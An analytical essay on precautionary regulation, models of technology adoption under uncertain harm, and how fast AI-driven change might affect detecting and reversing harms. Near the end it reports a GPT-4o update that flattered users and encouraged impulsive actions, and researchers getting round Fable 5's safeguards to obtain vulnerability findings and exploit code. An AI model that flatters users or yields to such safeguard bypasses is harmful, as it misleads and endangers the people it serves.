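Preserving meat with nitrites raised the same problem in the 1970s. Hansen and Tickner report that scientists found nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, and no single alternative did everything they did. American regulators reduced the permitted amount and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Nitrite residues eventually fell to a fifth of their earlier level, and the meat remained protected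 against botulism.

Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. They accepted only four as false alarms, partly because their definition was strict. It excluded the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, for example, because no government had restricted the vaccine. That scare began with a 1998 study of 12 children, and British vaccination rates fell before large studies found no link to autism.

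Nuclear power is a more debatable case. Critics argue that exaggerated fear stopped plant construction in the United States and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that high costs were already stopping construction before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and that waste and serious accidents were legitimate concerns. Both explanations could be partly right, which makes it difficult to classify a technology that people never fully adopted.

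The four accepted cases are also weak evidence of how often precaution blocks useful technology. Only two, saccharin and food irradiation, involved limits on a product or process. The other two were a mass vaccination against swine flu and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Counting cases also leaves out their size, and one mistaken ban on an important medicine could do more harm than dozens of unnecessary warning labels.

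The European Environment Agency's strongest argument for precaution is that a government can lift an unnecessary restriction, with delay as the main loss, but may be unable to undo the damage if it waits and the danger proves real. In its 2001 volume, the agency adds that governments tend to wait too long because the costs of prevention are immediate and fall on identifiable groups, while the harm from inaction is spread out and arrives later. The argument for precaution is persuasive for substances like lead and asbestos, which persist for decades. It is weaker for medicines, because a patient who dies during the delay cannot benefit when the government lifts the restriction. These deaths are also hard to identify, since nobody knows which patients the drug would have saved.

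The swine flu program shows how hard it can be to find a precaution that is easy to reverse. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu strain similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one soldier died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire American population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the program led to some deaths.

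One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. That would have followed Collingridge's advice, because unused vaccine harms nobody. But officials remembered 1957, when flu struck after doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses. They feared that if they waited, people would die before the vaccine reached them.

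## How fast to adopt a technology whose harms are unknown

Storing the swine flu vaccine in 1976 would have given officials time to learn whether an epidemic was coming. But they would have learned little about the vaccine's rare side effects, which become visible only after very many people have received it. Waiting makes sense if time alone will reveal a harm, but if only use can reveal it, fast adoption may be the quickest way to find out.

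Economists have modeled both situations. Their models are about AI, but the mathematics applies to any technology that might prove harmful.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster will occur at some unpredictable time, and from then on every industry still using the technology suffers damage. Only some industries can switch back at once.

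Let μ be the probability that the technology is dangerous, given that no disaster has happened yet. Let λ be the rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is dangerous, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. As time *t* passes without a disaster, μ changes at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The minus sign means that people grow less suspicious as long as nothing goes wrong. Their suspicion falls fastest when μ is one half, and slowly when they are already nearly certain either way. Equivalently, after *t* years without harm, the odds of danger, μ/(1 − μ), are e^(−λt) times their initial value.

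Hayhurst argued in 1925 that 27 months of leaded gasoline sales should have revealed at least some poisonings. Suppose he had started with a 50% suspicion that it was dangerous, and that any harm would take 40 years on average to show, with a constant chance of appearing each year. After 27 months, or 2.25 years, without visible harm, the odds of danger fall from 1 to e^(−2.25/40), about 0.945. The probability of danger is then 0.945/1.945, or 48.6%, so he should hardly have changed his mind. If the harm took only one year on average to show, the same 27 months would have cut his suspicion to about 10%.

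Even 48.6% overstates the strength of Hayhurst's evidence. A constant λ means that a disaster is as likely in the first year as in the fortieth, but a disease like mesothelioma almost never appears so soon after exposure. Early years without cases are therefore almost no evidence that a technology doesn't cause such a disease.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that an industry should switch when this year's gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That loss is the chance that the disaster strikes this year, multiplied by the chance that the industry cannot switch back and by everything it would then lose in future years. If every industry could switch back, the expected loss would be zero, and each should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one. In this model, adoption is therefore gradual only because industries may be unable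 to switch back. It starts in the industries where the damage would be smallest and spreads as a disaster comes to seem less likely.

Surprisingly, they find that a technology that improves faster may call for slower adoption. They assume that a more capable technology also does more damage, so an industry that can't stop using it suffers growing losses as it improves. If the loss starts at 1 a year and grows at rate *g*, and people discount the future at rate ρ, the total value today of all the losses is 1/(ρ − *g*). At a discount rate of 4%, that is 71 if the loss grows by 2.6% a year and 500 if it grows by 3.8%. Adopting too early risks all of these losses, while delaying by a year gives up only one year's gain.

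In their numerical example, the initial chance of danger is 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries cannot switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years for a technology that grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years for one that grows by 3.8%. But the first industries should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower-growing one, because it becomes clearly better than the old technology sooner. After about 22 years, the slower-growing technology should be the more widely adopted of the two.

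These figures are very sensitive to the assumptions. Raising the discount rate from 4% to 5% would cut the total from 500 to 83. If the damage is smaller than the benefit, the result reverses, and faster growth is a reason to adopt faster. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the inputs are uncertain.

In this model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order if the uses that are worst for society are safe for the company. A uniform tax on the technology would slow adoption but could not correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous industries until a set date. Governments eventually restricted DDT in a similar way, by use instead of by industry.

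### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people may learn nothing about a technology's harms just by waiting. His model has two periods. In the first, society adopts the technology to some degree *x*, between 0 (not at all) and 1 (fully). If the technology is harmful, the chance that people find out by the end of that period is also *x*, so they can't find out without using it and are certain to find out if they adopt it fully.

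Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The initial probability of harm is again μ. The discount factor δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the second period. The example here uses *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and δ = 0.9.

If people could learn nothing about the harms, they should adopt the technology whenever its benefit exceeds the expected damage, *b* > μ*d*. In the example, this holds when the chance of harm is below 0.25.

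Now suppose that use reveals the harm and that society can fully reverse its decision. Full adoption brings an expected *b* − μ*d* in the first period. If the technology turns out to be harmful, people abandon it and get nothing in the second period. If it is harmless, which has probability 1 − μ, they keep it and gain *b* again. The total expected value is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*), which is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. At a 30% chance of harm, society should expect to lose 0.2 in the first period, but it learns whether the technology is safe, and the chance to keep using it in the second period if it is safe is worth 0.63.

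If adoption is irreversible, whoever adopts in the first period is stuck in the second. Provided that society would adopt fully later if no harm had appeared, the expected value becomes

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first part is society's expected net benefit if it adopted to degree *x* now and fully later, regardless of what early use revealed. The second part is the value of learning. Learning helps only if the technology is harmful (μ), early use reveals this (*x*), and some people have not yet adopted it (1 − *x*). Each of them then avoids a net loss of *d* − *b*. Full adoption would reveal whether the technology is harmful, but this knowledge would have no value because everyone would already have adopted it.

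The best *x* is the one at which a little more adoption no longer raises the expected value. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b))

At a 20% chance of harm, this is 0.5 + 0.2/1.08, or about 0.69. The table shows the best first-period adoption for different chances of harm.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning, reversible | Learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
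| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | 0.69 |
| 27% | None | Full | 0.45 |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

If adoption is irreversible, someone optimistic about the technology should hold back when the chance of harm is 20%. When the chance is 27%, someone who would otherwise reject the technology should still try it on part of the population. Being able to reverse adoption also makes the best plan more valuable. At a 20% chance of harm, that plan is worth 0.92 if adoption is reversible and 0.43 if it is not.

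The formulas in the January 2024 draft give a reversible threshold of 0.61 instead of 0.39, and a partial adoption level of 0.94 instead of 0.69. In the draft, partial adoption also remains worthwhile up to a 33% chance of harm, but the correct limit is about 29%. The corrected figures follow from the draft's own payoffs and don't change its main argument. In the published article, Gans (2025) still concludes that learning by use generally favors faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

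### How well the models fit the five cases

Thalidomide seems to support Gans's argument in part. Doctors discovered the birth defects only through use, and Grünenthal could withdraw the drug within hours, but the children's injuries were permanent, so *d* has to include a lifetime of disability. If *d* were 400 instead of 4, fast adoption would be right only when the chance of harm was below about 0.5%. Tests on pregnant rabbits could also have revealed the harm before the launch. Gans calls this kind of testing "lab learning" and agrees that it is worth improving, though he doubts that it can reveal harms that depend on how a whole society responds.

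Acemoglu and Lensman's model fits thalidomide poorly for a different reason. They assume that an industry suffers no damage if it can switch back when disaster strikes, but thalidomide had already injured children by the time anyone recognized the disaster.

DDT was partly a case of learning by waiting. The instruments that detected DDT in eggs came from advances in chemistry that did not depend on how much farmers sprayed. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer birds while chemists developed the instruments.

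Discovering the harms of asbestos took both use and time. Its diseases take decades to appear, so using it in more buildings would not have revealed them any sooner. It would have added victims and made the material harder to remove. When a harm takes this long to appear, the sensible course is to start with a small group, follow it for decades and expand slowly, which is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's advice than to Gans's.

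Lobotomy does not fit Gans's assumption that people learn more about a technology when it is used more widely, because few doctors compared their patients with similar people who had not had surgery.

### Delayed and disputed evidence

Both models leave out much of what slowed correction in practice. In Gans's model, full use always exposes a harm by the end of the first period. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, a disaster may take a long time to arrive, but everyone recognizes it when it does. By contrast, specialists argued for decades over whether the evidence on lead showed any harm.

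A small change to Gans's reversible example shows how much this matters. Suppose that even under full adoption, a real harm comes to light in time only with probability *s*. The rest of the time, the disease has not yet appeared, or the seller has hidden or successfully disputed the evidence. Society then keeps using some harmful technologies in the second period, and full adoption is worthwhile only if

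μ < (1 + δ)b / ((1 + δ)d − δs(d − b))

The threshold is still 0.39 when *s* = 1, but it falls to 0.30 when *s* = 0.5 and to 0.25 when *s* = 0, the same as without any learning. The case for fast adoption is therefore weakest when a harm takes decades to appear or the seller controls the research, both of which were true of leaded gasoline.

Acemoglu and Lensman's equation has the same weakness. A lack of reported harm is reassuring only if people would have heard about any harm that occurred. When a company discourages reports, society's suspicion should fall more slowly than the equation implies, or not at all.

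*Breaking Bad News* (Meyer-ter-Vehn and Board, 2026) shows that full transparency is best for everyone when people learn only from harm to those around them. This holds even though early publicity about a danger can lead people to avoid the product, which leaves fewer cases for others to learn from.

### Combining use and waiting

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a society that learns about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting at a given scale. Some side effects become visible only after enough of both. In the model, expansion can't be reversed. They favor a limit on how far a company can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much it stands to gain. A company may expand more slowly than the limit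 allows, and if it does so because of bad news that only it has, society benefits too.

Expanding a technology's use gradually can be best even when using it is the only way to learn about it. *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) studies an investor who learns faster by investing more but cannot take the money back. Under certain conditions, the investor should invest in steps.

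All such plans depend heavily on how much a small trial can reveal. In Gans's model, adoption at 1% of full scale has a 1% chance of exposing a harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the first users reveal the most. With one plausible setting of their formula, a trial with 1% of the users needed for certainty has a 10% chance of producing useful information. That makes a limited release much more attractive than a rapid one. In a magazine article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans also calls for small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage.

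Guerreiro and colleagues also consider developers who are more optimistic than the rest of society, as Midgley was about lead. Making such developers pay for damage does not work well, because they expect the bill to be small. The researchers recommend that the regulator either approve a product at once or require a trial with a limited number of users and use the results to decide whether to permit a full release. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted such trials since Britain introduced them in 2015.

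Gans is more favorable to liability. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), he considers two rival technologies, either of which might be harmful, and finds that making sellers liable often works better than restricting a technology in advance. He also questions Collingridge's advice to keep several technical options open, because it can be better to concentrate research on the leading technology until its benefits outweigh even the harm it may turn out to do. It is hard to imagine research achieving this for leaded gasoline, since better engines would not have made lead less toxic to children.

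None of this works unless somebody looks for the harm. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that can spend resources either on developing a product or on investigating its dangers. In the model, a combination of fines, bans and investigations that leads the regulator to the right decisions also removes the company's reason to investigate. If the regulator would allow the product anyway, discovering a harm only brings a fine. If the regulator would otherwise ban the product, the company could save it by revealing how harmful it is, but the fine would then take all the profit. Getting companies to investigate may therefore require accepting some worse decisions by the regulator. The model is also optimistic in assuming that companies always publish what they find, since asbestos manufacturers did not.

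Gan (2026) argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that delaying a dangerous technology reduces the risk only to the extent that safety research progresses in the meantime.

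## What rapid AI-driven change would remove from this process, and what it would add

The economic models of adoption follow one technology at a time and hold everything else constant while people find out whether it is safe. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organization Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century's worth of new technology in a decade. People would then have to find and correct many mistakes at once, but they would still think and pass laws at roughly their current speed, and illnesses would take about as long to develop as they do now.

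### A century of technology in ten years

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's research capacity grows about 25-fold a year, because companies run their models on 2.5 times as much computing power each year and get ten times as much work out of each unit of it. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of the work. Once AI does as much research as all humans together, the total would grow at nearly AI's rate. In 2025, they thought AI would probably reach that point within two decades, and possibly much sooner.

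Progress would grow more slowly than research, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research to increase about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to be safe, because experiments also take time and equipment. Even in their cautious scenario, research grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

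The allowance for experiments is the weakest step in MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, because they assume its size without deriving it from data. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however capable its designers are. Companies could run ten times as many trials side by side, but they would need far more patients and clinics. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI would design much better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. They add that average progress could be very fast even if medicine progressed little, and they accept that drug development would speed up less than mathematics or computing. All five of the reversed technologies were physical products or procedures, for which the forecast is least certain.

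People would still make decisions at their usual pace while technology advanced faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In that decade, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting to develop one, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. The effect on decisions would be much the same as if technology had advanced at its usual pace but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that learning by "trial and error on the timescale of human lifetimes will be too slow." They do not claim that the fast century would be worse than a slow one.

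### Latency at ten times the pace

Grünenthal sold thalidomide in West Germany for four years. If sales had grown and spread ten times as fast, those four years of sales would have fit into less than five months. Babies would still have been born about eight months after the drug injured them, so sales would have peaked before the first injured children were born at term.

The same reasoning applies to any harm with a fixed latency. Let *L* be the latency and *R* the rest of the detection lag, which is the time researchers need to gather cases, make measurements and persuade specialists. Suppose that technology moves *k* times as fast and that research into harms speeds up equally. Specialists then establish the cause after *L* + *R*/*k* years. During that time, society introduces as much new technology as it once did in

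k(L + R/k) = kL + R

years. At the old pace the figure was *L* + *R*, so the speed-up adds (*k* − 1)*L*. The whole disadvantage comes from the latency.

The table applies this to three harms at ten times the pace. The latency for lead is a rough estimate based on the years between a toddler's exposure and tests at school.

| Harm | Old detection lag | Latency | New detection lag | New technology by then, in years at the old rate |
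|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide: birth defects | 4.5 years | 0.7 years | 1.1 years | 11 |
| Leaded gasoline: lower IQ | 50 years | About 5 years | 9.5 years | 95 |
| Asbestos: mesothelioma | 64 years | 40 years | 42.4 years | 424 |

Specialists would discover all of these harms sooner in calendar time. The gain would be largest for lead, about 40 years, because most of the delay came from poor measurements, missing comparison groups and the industry's control of research. But faster science would not necessarily remove those obstacles. If the industry had controlled research for just as long, the lag would have stayed at 50 years, and 500 years' worth of technology would have arrived in the meantime.

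Faster research makes little difference for mesothelioma, because the first cases would still take 40 years to appear. By then, society would have adopted as much new technology as it would have in 400 years at the old rate, and much of it might depend on the harmful product.

More undetected harms would also overlap. If society adopts one seriously harmful technology every five years and each harm takes 40 years to detect, about eight such technologies are in use undetected at any time. If adoption were ten times faster and detection still took 40 years, there would be about 80. A sick person might have been exposed to dozens of them, and researchers would struggle to tell which one caused the illness. Just one other exposure, smoking, made the link between asbestos and lung cancer much harder to see.

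### Comparisons, investigators, regulators and substitutes

Of the six conditions that helped people correct earlier mistakes, rapid AI-driven change would most reduce the time for a harm to appear before exposure becomes widespread. Its effect on the other five would be mixed.

Unexposed people, such as the East Germans in the case of thalidomide, would be harder to find for comparison if products reached every country within months. With software, a company can still create a comparison group by giving a new version to randomly chosen users and keeping the rest on the old one. That group is better than the ones Selikoff had for asbestos or Needleman had for lead. But the test detects only effects that the company measures and that appear before the test ends.

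AI could help independent investigators a great deal. Lenz spent much of 1961 visiting families and asking about their medicines. An outsider with AI could search thousands of records for the same pattern in an afternoon, but only with access to those records. The companies that sell AI own the most capable models and the logs of how people use them. If they share neither, outside researchers will be in much the same position as the scientists who could not afford to test Kehoe's theory about lead.

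Regulators would keep their legal power to stop a product, but more new technology would arrive during each month of procedure. The hearing on DDT lasted seven months. At ten times the pace, as much new technology would arrive in that time as used to arrive in almost six years. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes a June 2026 post in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, complained of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus." AI could help officials read the testimony in a case like DDT, which ran to 9,312 pages, but witnesses would still need time to answer one another, and the losing side would still want to appeal.

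Faster invention should help most by providing substitutes sooner. Psychiatrists began to use lobotomy in 1935 and had no good alternative until chlorpromazine almost 20 years later. Finding such a drug in two years would have spared tens of thousands of people the operation. But a new substitute has no safety record, and even a proven one can fail. South Africa replaced DDT with insecticides that had worked well elsewhere, and malaria still came back. A society that rushes to adopt substitutes might have to withdraw one after another as their harms appear.

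### Errors that nobody can learn from

The last condition is that people survive the damage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot protect humanity from dangers that would destroy or permanently cripple it, because there would be no opportunity to learn from the error. People learned to deal with poisonous plants, car accidents and epidemics by suffering from them and adapting, and humanity as a whole always recovered. Bostrom contrasted these with the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and checking this was useful only before the test.

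In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom does not claim to know that the urn contains one.

Faster technological change does not by itself make each new invention more likely to be catastrophic. Suppose that each year's worth of technology at the old pace carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal error. The total risk over ten years is then about 1% at the old pace and about 9.5% at ten times that pace. A century at the old pace would produce the same amount of technology as those ten fast years, with the same 9.5% risk. Speed raises the risk from a given amount of technology only if it leaves people less prepared for each invention,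 as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to. It could lower that risk if defenses arrived before the dangers they protect against.

This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse want some institutions in place before the acceleration starts. They propose, for example, spreading control of AI among many parties and building AI tools that help groups make decisions. If Bostrom is right about fatal errors, such preparations have to draw on theory, tests and smaller accidents rather than experience with the error itself.

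### The case that adoption will stay slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that technology in use would speed up nearly as much. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, the decision to adopt a product, and its spread through society. AI methods may improve very fast, but most benefits and harms come from use, which spreads only as fast as people and organizations change their habits.

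Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, electric generators did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines, reorganize the work, and hire and train people differently. They learned how by experimenting, one industry at a time.

High-stakes uses tend to spread even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 ways organizations use software to predict people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop. Mistakes on the road can hurt people, so developers could expand each round of testing only a little beyond the last. The program AlphaZero, whose mistakes hurt nobody, taught itself chess in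 hours.

If they are right, the calculation about latency becomes less alarming, because the danger to people depends on how fast new technologies come into wide use. Suppose invention speeds up tenfold but adoption only doubles in speed. During a latency of 40 years, society would adopt as much technology as it used to adopt in 80 years, rather than in 400.

Some of the reversed technologies, however, could spread faster than electricity because they fit into existing habits. Drivers could burn leaded gasoline without redesigning anything, and it took over most of the American market in about a decade. A doctor could switch a patient from a barbiturate to thalidomide in one appointment. An update to software that people already use can spread without anyone deciding to adopt it.

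The essay's figures on AI use are also old. They date from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a model released three days earlier as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people." Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish availability from use, and many of those people had probably not tried the new model yet. Still, the spread of electricity offers no example of a product reaching so many customers in three days.

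Slow adoption also depends partly on governments maintaining regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor credit regulation, such as the FDA's supervision of medical devices, with holding back dangerous uses, and they want governments to regulate new high-stakes uses as they arise. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, American regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. A government that feared falling behind a rival could relax such rules, and adoption would then be faster than history suggests.

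### More ideas than tests

So far, AI seems to have sped up the production of scientific ideas more than the testing of them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 637 scientists. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Around 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments and data collection.

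Checking AI output uses up part of the time that AI saves. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) quotes Codreanu's finding that 89% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the savings on checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Hall notes that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

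How much AI speeds up a field depends largely on how the field checks its results. A computer can verify a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a protein and test it in a living system to verify what it does. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that AI can propose many new drug molecules, but experimental validation remains slow and expensive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

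A backlog of drugs injures nobody while the drugs wait for testing. In that sense the survey supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since slow tests are holding back fast invention. But companies with thousands of promising candidates may press regulators to accept shorter trials. A shorter trial may catch an immediate poison, but it is even less likely to catch a harm that takes years to appear.

Estimates of the overall speed-up vary widely. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI model. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the company estimates that AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16, but by only about two with current technology, and only in fields that work mainly with computers. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. A doubling in computational fields falls far short of a tenfold acceleration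 of technology as a whole, although the upper estimate would exceed it.

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI and have the data. Codreanu and colleagues did publish results unfavorable to their employer's product, such as the growing backlog. But research on tetraethyllead shows the risk of relying on sellers' studies that outsiders cannot repeat.

AI may also narrow what scientists study. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) describes a *Nature* study of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others, but the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%, and researchers engaged with one another's work 22% less. A narrower range of topics could make harms harder to find, because they have often come to light through unfashionable work such as Patterson's.

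### AI as a means of finding harm

AI could shorten the part of the detection lag that depends on research, either by predicting a harm before a product goes on sale or by identifying it sooner afterward.

Computer prediction has worked well for some chemical hazards. In a 2018 paper in *Toxicological Sciences*, Luechtefeld and colleagues trained a program on a database of more than 800,000 chemical properties and hazards. Its accuracy was between 80 and 95% for nine kinds of hazard, such as skin irritation and acute poisoning, averaged over harmful and harmless substances. When laboratories repeated the standard animal tests for several of these hazards, they got the same answer between 78 and 96% of the time. The program was therefore about as reliable as the tests it might replace, and it could screen thousands of chemicals that nobody had tested on animals.

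But such a program learns from past tests. In 1957 few companies had tested drugs on pregnant animals, so it would have had little data from which to learn that a sedative could deform a fetus. Most of the nine hazards also appear within days or weeks. Predicting a cancer that takes 40 years to develop is much harder, and there are far fewer reliable cases to learn from.

Anthropic reports in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* that its models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Designing such proteins is an early step in making some drugs, and it used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. The result shows that AI can speed up biological research, which will also add to the number of new substances that need safety checks.

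Once a product is on sale, AI can search reports and medical records for patterns. The World Health Organization's drug monitoring center in Uppsala, Sweden, was an early user of this method. In 2000, Lindquist and colleagues reported in *Drug Safety* on a neural network that searched the center's database for unexpected combinations of drugs and reactions. They ran it on data up to early 1993 and checked the results against later reference books. Of the combinations it flagged, 44% turned out to be recognized reactions, and 85% of those it did not flag were still absent from the books. That 44% rate is high enough to make the flags useful to an investigator, but too low to justify withdrawing a drug.

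Other monitoring software has failed in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One reason was that the program had learned to use antibiotic prescriptions as a clue. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis, so the clue came too late to help.

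A program that read birth records from every hospital could probably have flagged thalidomide's scattered cases months earlier. If it had also read the mothers' prescriptions, it might have pointed to the drug. It would still have missed tablets that women had borrowed or forgotten taking.

For harms that take longer to appear, AI makes archives such as the stored blood that linked DDT to breast cancer more useful, but it cannot recreate samples that nobody collected. It also cannot detect mesothelioma in workers who have not yet developed it, although it might help researchers find earlier signs of damage, such as fibers in the lungs.

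### AI products withdrawn so far

AI companies have already withdrawn products after release, and much faster than anyone withdrew the five older technologies.

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the problem was clear by Sunday. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

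OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the score that had kept flattery in check. Before release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users. Their satisfaction was poor evidence in this case because people enjoy flattery.

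The other withdrawal followed a reported security weakness, with no reported injuries. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity organizations. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

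The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), includes the log of a script that sent "hi" to the model about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m.

In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day.

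| | Thalidomide (West Germany) | GPT-4o update | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to decision to stop | 4 years | 3 days | 3 days |
| Decision to end of access | Tablets remained in homes | About 2 days | Under 5 hours |
| What users had instead | Other sedatives | The earlier version | Older Claude models |
| Outcome | Later return under strict controls | Update withdrawn | Restored after 19 days |

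Whether the government was right to act is disputed. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger, found that less capable models could identify the same weaknesses and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. The government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined the case, so outsiders could not weigh its reasons. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticized the lack of rules on how the government could switch off a model. If Anthropic's account is correct, the unusually short withdrawal was a false alarm.

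Both companies could act so quickly because the models ran on computers that they or their business partners controlled. Customers had no copies of the product, whereas thalidomide tablets had remained in bathroom cabinets. The companies could also replace the models with older versions that people had already tried. But a company cannot undo what its model has already done, and restoring the old GPT-4o did not reverse any decision that a user had made with the new version's encouragement.

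These cases provide little evidence about slow harms, because both problems came to light within days. A weekend was long enough to notice crude flattery, but too short to show whether years of milder flattery make people lonelier or more dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, and the version they restored belonged to the same model, so any slow effect could have continued. Chatbots have been in mass use only since late 2022, so nobody could yet have found a harm that takes ten years to appear.

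Being able to roll back software quickly does not make the products of AI-assisted research easier to withdraw. If AI helps a company invent a building material that turns out to cause cancer, someone will still have to remove it from the walls.

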